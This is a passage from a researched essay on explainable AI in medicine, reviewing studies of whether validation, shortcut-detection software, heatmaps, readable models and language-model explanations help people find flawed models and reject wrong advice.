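He also rejects the usual lesson of the asthma rule. Every patient's outcome in the pneumonia records reflects the care that patient received, so a doctor who corrects the asthma term leaves the same problem in many other terms. He thinks the mistake was using data about treated patients to decide who needed treatment. He would state exactly which decision a model is for, test the model on that decision, and discourage other uses. The uncorrected model might still help a hospital find patients who are likely to die despite standard care and therefore need more.

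This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that editing one curve makes the model safe. The comparison with drugs is weaker. Doctors accept aspirin without needing to know how it works because they have a great deal of evidence from patients, and few models have similar evidence. A model may also depend on local habits, while aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital. Other philosophers have replied that a readable model can do more good than a more accurate one if doctors use it better, but that claim would also need experimental evidence.

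### The case in 2026

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose 49 authors include Ghassemi, brings these criticisms together. They argue that if a post hoc explanation matched everything the model computes, we would have a readable model and need no separate explanation. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful or we don't know whether it is faithful. They want experts to check a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance without making claims about its internals.

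An explanation can leave things out and still be right about what it includes, so the dilemma proves less than it seems to. The workers who deleted email headers from the newsgroup classifier had only short lists of words to go on, and the classifier still improved. Afroogh and colleagues also limit their criticism to post hoc explanations. They do not object to readable models, and they support technical work on model internals as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the world.

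They could also demand evidence from their opponents. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that few prospective studies have tested whether explanations improve doctors' diagnoses or reduce errors.

### Four ways to test a model

The sceptics would put a model through several tests that go beyond the usual held-out test:

- **Testing at other hospitals**, often called external validation, measures performance on patients from places that supplied no training data.
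- **Testing by subgroup** measures it separately for groups such as women, or patients over 80.
- **A randomized trial** lets chance decide which patients or staff get the model's help, and compares what happens to the patients.
- **Monitoring** continues to compare predictions with outcomes once the model is in use.

A Danish system shows why a trial can matter even when a model is accurate. The system monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognize about 75% of cardiac arrests on their own. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that on past calls the system caught more cases than the dispatchers did, and caught them sooner. A randomized trial then found no significant difference between dispatchers who received alerts and those who did not, because those who received alerts rarely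 acted on them adequately.

No accuracy test could have revealed this. But the result is also a problem for the sceptics, because proven accuracy was not enough to make people use the system. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers distrusted it because it raised many false alarms and gave no reasons. The trial did not test whether giving reasons would have helped.

### What each test would catch

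Suppose a hospital trains a model to decide which pneumonia patients can go home, and the model learns four patterns that really are in the data. The first is that a label from a particular scanner means higher risk, because the hospital uses that scanner for its sickest patients. The others are that asthma means lower risk, that youth means lower risk (which is true on average but not for patients with cancer), and that a visit from a priest means higher risk. (Abgrall and colleagues mention a real intensive-care model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted death.)

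| Pattern | Other hospitals | Subgroups | Randomized trial | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner label | Catch it if their labels differ | Miss it unless someone compares images with and without the label | Misses it if run at the same hospital | Catches it once the hospital changes scanners |
| Asthma | Miss it if asthmatics get intensive care there too | Miss it, even among asthmatics | Catches it if enough asthmatics take part | Catches it after asthmatics have died at home |
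| Youth | Miss the error, because young cancer patients are few | Catch it if someone tests age and cancer together | Misses it, because young cancer patients are few | Catches it slowly, if staff count deaths by group |
| Priest's visit | Catch it if customs differ | Miss it | Misses it if customs stay the same | Catches it once customs change |

The asthma rule is the hardest to catch. In the invented hospital described earlier, 2% of asthmatics died in intensive care, and 30% would have died at home. A subgroup test compares the model's predictions for asthmatics with the records, and the model passes because both give a death rate of 2%.

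In a randomized trial, either doctors or the model would choose 200 of every 1,000 patients to send home. If the doctors chose patients without asthma and the model chose asthmatics, 106 of the 1,000 would die under the doctors and 156 under the model, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. But if only 20 of the 1,000 patients had asthma, the totals would be 124 and 129, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. The trial could also catch the error only if no one had already noticed the rule, because an ethics committee would otherwise refuse to approve it.

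Monitoring has a different weakness, because it will reveal the error only when someone follows the model's advice. If doctors overrule the model and keep sending asthmatics to intensive care, about 2% of them will still die, and the model will appear accurate.

### Knowing what to test

Filling in the table was easy because we already knew the four patterns. Caruana answers the sceptics that people need to see a model to learn what to test. His team had no reason to suspect chest pain until they saw in a readable model that it lowered the predicted risk. The 46 features in the pneumonia records can be combined into 15,180 sets of three. Nobody could examine a subgroup of patients for each set, and many subgroups would be too small to show anything.

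Rudin shares the sceptics' distrust of post hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she also distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, much as London does. Her disagreement with the sceptics is over whether inspecting a readable model finds errors that testing would miss.

Software may now be able to do some of the looking. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that searches for shortcuts in text classifiers:

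1. A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false.
2. The system runs these programs on the training data and keeps the patterns that predict a label, then checks that they also do so on a separate portion of the data.
3. It rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and measures how much the classifier's answer shifts.
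4. It uses the patterns as group labels to retrain the classifier.

Step 3 matters because a pattern in the data may not affect the model. Ravuru and Srivastava tried the system on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It found ten patterns in the training data, such as negative words in contradictions. The BERT classifier relied on nine of them and the RoBERTa classifier on six. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were far more likely to be contradictions, but neither classifier relied on this pattern.

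They also tested it on classifiers that detect toxic comments, which often make mistakes when a comment mentions a group such as Muslims. Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier project had reached 70.1% on the worst group using labels people wrote by hand. But the search did not find the patterns for "male" and "female", and it cannot find shortcuts that are too vague to express as a rule, such as a writing style.

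Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built a method to search for shortcuts in audio classifiers. They trained five classifiers on clips in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five learned to use the accompanying sound. The training clips for the liquid-sound classifier all included women speaking. It scored 0.847 on similar clips and 0.579 on clips without the speech, where 0.5 is chance.

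The software looks for these shortcuts by silencing short stretches of a recording to see which ones affect the answer. Six audio models describe the stretches that do, and a language model lists the recurring descriptions for a person to read. The list clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, but described the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, only as "continuous sound". It also included false leads, such as an "explosion" in recordings of applause.

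Both systems weaken Caruana's argument, because they found errors in models that nobody could read. But they don't show that testing can work without explanations, since the audio search starts from a form of feature attribution. Both systems looked for shortcuts that most people would recognize as irrelevant. A similar search of the pneumonia data could easily find that the model relies on asthma. To complete step 3, though, the software would need the right answer for an asthmatic patient sent home, which the records don't contain. A physician would still have to judge whether the pattern was an error.

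### What the law expects of people

European and American rules both give people a role in catching a model's errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Abgrall and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how explainable a model must be.

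Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation left the oversight duties unchanged but postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

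In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if those professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption has been in force since December 2016 and does not cover software that analyzes medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance gives the agency's interpretation and is not binding, so it has no compliance deadline like the European one.

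Neither rule requires evidence that the people checking the model can find an error that fits the data. A doctor could know which features a pneumonia model used, compare its prediction for asthmatics with the hospital's records, and find that the two agreed.

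## Do people notice a flaw they were not told about?

A doctor can overrule a model's error only after noticing it. When she inspects a model before use, nobody can tell her which error to look for. Researchers have simulated this by giving people a model with a hidden flaw and asking whether they would trust it. The participants were mostly students, data scientists and online workers, not experts inspecting models from their own field.

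### Wolves and huskies

The most encouraging result comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who developed LIME. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

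Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten photographs of wolves and huskies with a classifier's answers. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that most influenced the classifier's answer, and responded to the same questions again.

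| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot, but the test conditions made the flaw easier to notice. Twelve students suspected the snow before seeing any explanation, probably because the classifier's two mistakes pointed to it. On a held-out test from the same data, the classifier would have made no such mistakes, because every wolf would have stood in snow. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have made them distrust that one too.

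Software that searches for shortcuts also needs examples that expose them. Ravuru and Srivastava screen each suspected cue by looking at training examples that contain the cue but do not have the label it predicts. The cue passes to the next test if the classifier assigns that label to these examples more often than to examples without the cue. The 20 training photographs included no husky in snow, so this screening would have had no examples to check.

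LIME's developers also asked online workers to choose between two classifiers for the atheism and Christianity posts. One relied on author names and header information, and the developers had trained the other after removing many of these misleading words by hand. This lowered accuracy on held-out posts to 88.6% but raised it on web pages to 69.0%. The workers compared explanations of six posts side by side and were good at picking the classifier that did better on web pages. Anyone who relied on the held-out test would have picked the wrong one. The workers did best when software selected posts that together covered the most important words. But comparing two models is easier than inspecting one, because people can look for differences between them.

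People may not notice a flaw by looking at mistakes alone. The developers mention an earlier study of the same posts in which people examined many mistakes without noticing the problem. They add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for these posts that would not work elsewhere.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger set of experiments with 1,150 online workers, including the one with wolves and huskies. Workers studied a classifier's answers along with explanations, then predicted its answers to new images without seeing explanations. Their predictions were worse after uninformative explanations than after none. In the wolf and husky experiment, half of the classifier's answers they studied were wrong, a far higher share than someone would see when inspecting a model that does well on its held-out test.

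### Planting a flaw

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a flaw that nobody suspects. Their models estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To create a flawed model, they added a shortcut to the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" group. Other shortcuts were vertical stripes and a blurred background.

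They then checked that the model really relied on the shortcut by computing a score:

score = P(model(x with shortcut) = j | model(x) ≠ j)

Here x is an image without the shortcut, and j is the class that the shortcut indicates. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag makes it assign 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut.

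With both kinds of model available, they could measure how useful a heatmap would be in three situations.

| Situation | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | The flawed model's heatmap for an image with the shortcut, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut | The heatmap reveals the flaw |
| Unknown flaw | The flawed and sound models' heatmaps for an image without the shortcut | The inspector gets no warning |
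| False alarm | The flawed and sound models' heatmaps for an image with the shortcut | A sound model may look flawed |

Similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for two random images. The next table gives bone-age results for two methods. The gradient method highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the answer most. Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative values as it works backward through the network.

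| Method and shortcut | Known flaw | Unknown flaw | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, tag | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Guided Backprop, tag | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gradient, blur | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Guided Backprop, blur | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Both methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but neither revealed the blur. They also partly highlighted the tag for sound models that did not rely on it. Guided Backprop was best at showing a known tag but also the most likely to raise a false alarm.

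Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no reliable warning of an unknown flaw. Their figures for Guided Backprop support this better than those for the gradient method. The gradient heatmaps of flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so they did differ. But an inspector has only one model and so can't compare the two. We would also need to know how much the heatmaps of two sound models differ before treating the difference as a sign of a flaw.

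### Why a flawed model can look sound

An explanation of a single answer covers only what was in the input. If an X-ray has no tag, the heatmap can't highlight one, and a model that relies on tags has to use something else in the image.

Of the two invented pneumonia models in the earlier example, one computes its score as opacity + 2 × marker, and the other as 3 × opacity. Suppose a heatmap shows each feature's share of the score.

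| | Model that uses the marker | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray with an opacity and a marker | opacity 33%, marker 67% | opacity 100% |
| X-ray with an opacity only | opacity 100% | opacity 100% |

On the X-ray without a marker, the two explanations are identical and seem medically sensible. To find the flaw, a radiologist has to see an X-ray with the marker. If 5% of X-rays have one, a random sample of ten will contain none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). Grouping heatmaps from a whole dataset makes her less likely to miss the marker. A GAM doesn't have this problem, because the physician can see its asthma term whichever patient she has in mind.

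A blur is harder to find, even in an image that has one, because a heatmap can show that the background mattered but not that its blurriness did.

Concept-based explanations have a different limitation, because someone has to choose which concepts to test. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues had a radiologist mark the regions examined to judge bone age, such as the wrist, and used these as concepts. The method detected the model's reliance on the tag when they included the tag as a concept, but when they tested only the medical concepts, the results for flawed and sound models did not differ significantly. They also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

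The researchers also tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer. For a tagged X-ray, a flawed model's list had more tagged images near the top. But to find the flaw, an inspector would have to start with a tagged X-ray and notice what the top images had in common.

### The blinded study

In an experiment from the same project, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants saw the classifier's answers either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

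| | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the flawed model had been warned about the flaw and saw concept-based explanations. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanation methods is effective when people do not already know about the flaw.

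Among people who got no warning, all three kinds of explanation still lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. Those who saw heatmaps or concepts may have become suspicious of that model in particular, because their median rating of the sound model was still 4. But those who saw influential training images gave both models a median of 3, so they may just have become more cautious. The medians also don't show how many people identified the shortcut, and a hospital with several reviewers might need only one of them to do so.

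### Seeing the wrong reason without rejecting the model

An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), suggests that people can hesitate even when a heatmap shows them the problem. It recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% had experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated whether the company should sell the model, again from 1 to 5.

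One of the models had learned to identify dog breeds by the image backgrounds. In its training images, for instance, beagles always appeared in a canyon and pugs on a highway. The test photographs had the same backgrounds. Most participants said that the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Yet the median rating was 2 with two of the heatmap methods and 3 with the third, and some people still recommended the model.

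Participants gave a much lower rating to a model trained on random labels, with a median of 1 or 2. But their main reason was that its answers were wrong, and they seldom mentioned the heatmaps. Judging a model by its answers is a poor way to find a data-consistent error, because a model with such an error gives mostly right answers on cases like those in its training data. The researchers caution that participants may have relied on the answers because they could recognize dogs themselves, and might behave differently on a task they knew nothing about.

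The ratings of 2 are lower than any that unwarned people gave the flawed model in the 2022 study, possibly because these backgrounds filled much of the picture.

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

Some heatmaps look sensible whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this without human participants in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A heatmap that describes what the network learned should then change completely. The heatmaps from the gradient method and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and a related method stayed almost the same.

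They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize its training data, and its answers for new images are no better than guesses. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a properly trained network. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any model, produces similar pictures.

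Multiplying the gradient by the input can have a similar effect. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their product is 0 whatever the network has learned. Only the digit can be highlighted, and the heatmap will seem to show that the network used it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome of these tests depends on the task and the data. The researchers made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object in these images and passed the test. A method that fails one test may therefore still be useful elsewhere, but a radiologist can't tell from a convincing heatmap whether it reflects what her model has learned. Grad-CAM, which exposed the sugar beet network's reliance on agar, passed the 2018 tests.

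### When people can read the whole model

GAM curves are always faithful to the model, so any failure to notice an error in them is the reader's. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists read these curves. The team included Caruana and Harsha Nori, who support the tool and helped build it, so the study was partly a test of their own work.

The researchers observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six worked with a GAM and five with SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The models used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers based six problems on what other data scientists said went wrong in their daily work. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as someone might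 do to fill in missing values. The models then learned that being 38 sharply raised the chance of a high income. This was a data-consistent error because the altered records did contain that pattern.

The researchers asked each participant about the relationship between age and income, which drew attention to the right plot, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that three categories of government worker were the same. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

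Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some saw the real plots, and others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable. But few people in either group mentioned a specific suspicion, and about two-thirds of participants overall leaned toward using the model. Some invented reasons for what they saw. One person thought the model was correct to predict that widowed people earn more, because they are more likely to inherit.

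With the GAM, people read the plots more accurately and with less effort than with SHAP, and they were more skeptical of the model when the feature names were wrong. Still, they did not necessarily question an error that was visible in a curve. The physician who edited the sepsis model did question odd stretches of its curves, but he knew the field, had trained the model himself and was looking for things to fix. The participants in this study knew machine learning, but most of them had not used the dataset before.

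### When more information makes a flaw harder to notice

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani had 83 online workers review a model's predictions about which law graduates would pass the bar exam. They did not tell the workers that the model used only race and gender. It predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

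Each participant saw eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. Another group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw these plus charts of the candidate's scores and the real results of similar candidates. All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule.

In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody described the rule correctly, and only three people came close, for instance by naming race along with family income. People who saw everything trusted the model more than those who saw the least.

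Correll and colleagues chose the extra information to mislead people, so the study doesn't show that a well-designed explanation would also mislead them. Eight cases is also a small number from which to work out a rule. But the misleading material was ordinary, and a well-meaning developer could easily put accuracy figures and similar cases on a doctor's screen.

### A signal that software can detect

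The most direct reply to the 2022 study came later that year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues. They argued that the study's similarity measures were hard to interpret. To show this, they made artificial heatmaps that were either perfect or pure noise. On the measure for known flaws, the perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

They proposed training a classifier to tell flawed models from sound ones by their explanations. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. Random guessing would score 0.5.

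| Shortcut and image set | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Noise, dSprites | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Square, 3dshapes (solid shapes) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Noise, 3dshapes | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On the 3dshapes images, the classifier recognized flawed models almost perfectly from heatmaps, even when the images lacked the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. Explanations of ordinary inputs can therefore contain information about a hidden flaw. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these heatmaps that a person could use, and they did not test any people.

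The classifier also had an advantage over an inspector because it learned from 140 models that the researchers had already marked as flawed or sound. All the flawed models, in training and in the test, had the same shortcut. A hospital usually has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. Even if such a classifier worked on medical models, it would show only that a model was probably flawed, and a physician would still need to know what the flaw was before she could judge or repair it.

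False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 80% of flawed models and 80% of sound ones, and one model in 20 is flawed. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so more than four-fifths of its warnings would be false.

Newer methods are meant to present such information in a form people can use. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the parts of training images that most influenced a model's answer about a new image. They first measure whether learning from a training image would push the model's parameters in the same direction as learning from the new image. They then compute which pixels of the training image affect this measure most. They report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heatmaps missed. Like the list of sounds from the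 software by Bolaños and colleagues, this gives an inspector something she can recognize, but she still has to realize that it shouldn't affect the answer.

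## Do explanations help people reject a wrong answer?

A doctor has to decide whether a model's answer is right for her patient, but she does not have to work out what is wrong with the model. She has examined the patient herself, so she can compare the answer with her own judgment. Regulators and developers have hoped that explanations would help her catch the model's mistakes.

To test whether explanations help people reject wrong answers, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong. They measure whether people understand an explanation, whether they trust the model more, and whether they reject its wrong answers while still accepting its right ones. These outcomes are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a model correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients. There are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects the model's answer chooses the other one.

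| Invented figures | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 patients) | 64 | 72 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 patients) | 10 | 18 |
| Doctor's correct diagnoses | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 2 = 74 |

With explanations, the doctor follows the model more often and would probably report more trust in it on a questionnaire. Her accuracy is unchanged, but she catches 2 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10.

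Few studies measure this last outcome. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table shows how many of them measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better with explanations | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
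| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Not accepting wrong answers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In one of the two studies with bad results in the last row, clinicians accepted the model's answer 86% of the time even on cases the researchers had deliberately misclassified. Both studies with good results used explanations designed to keep people from accepting answers uncritically, such as contrasting explanations shown together.

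The evidence is also weak. Nearly two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, a rule that would cover at least three of the experiments described below.

### How far wrong advice misleads experts

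*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People can miss something because the machine did not flag it, or give up a correct judgment because the machine contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one to a standard category. The researchers supplied a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

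| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. These figures may not carry over to everyday practice, because the experiment used no real product and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. The experiment did not test explanations. Dratsch later told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions might each reduce the bias.

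Wrong advice can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less. A heatmap would probably not help, because a model that misses a tumor may not have responded to it at all.

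Some of this effect may depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. Roy and colleagues also cite an older study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the sensitivity of the least skilled readers by 0.016 and lowered that of the six most skilled by 0.145, so an average over all readers can hide harm to the best ones.

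### A biased model and its heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations help clinicians reject a wrong answer. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

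Each clinician received nine of these descriptions, eight of which matter here. Two came without advice, to establish a baseline. Three came with estimates from a standard model, and three with estimates from a biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see a heatmap with each estimate.

The biased models were deliberately trained to use the wrong features. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

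| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | No explanation | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. They could have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss, but they almost certainly did not recover all of it.

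If we take the figures in the table at face value, the model without explanations lowers clinicians' average accuracy once biased answers make up more than about a fifth of cases, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is 0.20. With heatmaps, the threshold is about a third. A fault that affects only a few patients, as the asthma rule did, could therefore go unnoticed while clinicians' average accuracy improved.

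To recognize the bias from a heatmap over the bones, a clinician has to realize that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Even then, she does not know that the answer is wrong, because many patients over 80 do have pneumonia. The clinicians also saw only three biased estimates, mixed with three sound ones, so they had little chance to learn the pattern.

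### Readable models can also hide a mistake

Heatmaps are hard to interpret, so a readable model might help people more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people, who used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. The models all worked in the same way, but only some people could see how the model calculated its predictions. The researchers also varied the number of features the model used.

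People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who saw a transparent model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded them.

This result is a reason for caution about displaying a GAM's curves beside every prediction. It is less relevant to physicians who study those curves before a hospital uses the model, because they can take their time and have no prediction to make. The participants were also lay people, who may have had no strong opinion about apartment prices.

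### When the model writes out its reasons

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which a doctor should be able to check more easily than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan.

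One group worked without help. The others received the output of GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations, and the middle column refers to the first diagnosis on the list.

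| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over working without help | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were the most accurate. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but the third row gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with no explanation. They seem to have been more accurate because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and because they were more willing to follow it when it was right.

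The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. The chain of thought still had an advantage after one statistical adjustment, but it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format.

How often radiologists followed wrong chains of thought is also uncertain. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases in that format, and 23 radiologists saw them. The researchers counted a radiologist as following GPT-4 if the two diagnoses matched, so some may have made the same mistake independently.

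The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other options. Format clearly matters, but chains of thought compare less favorably with a bare diagnosis than with the list.

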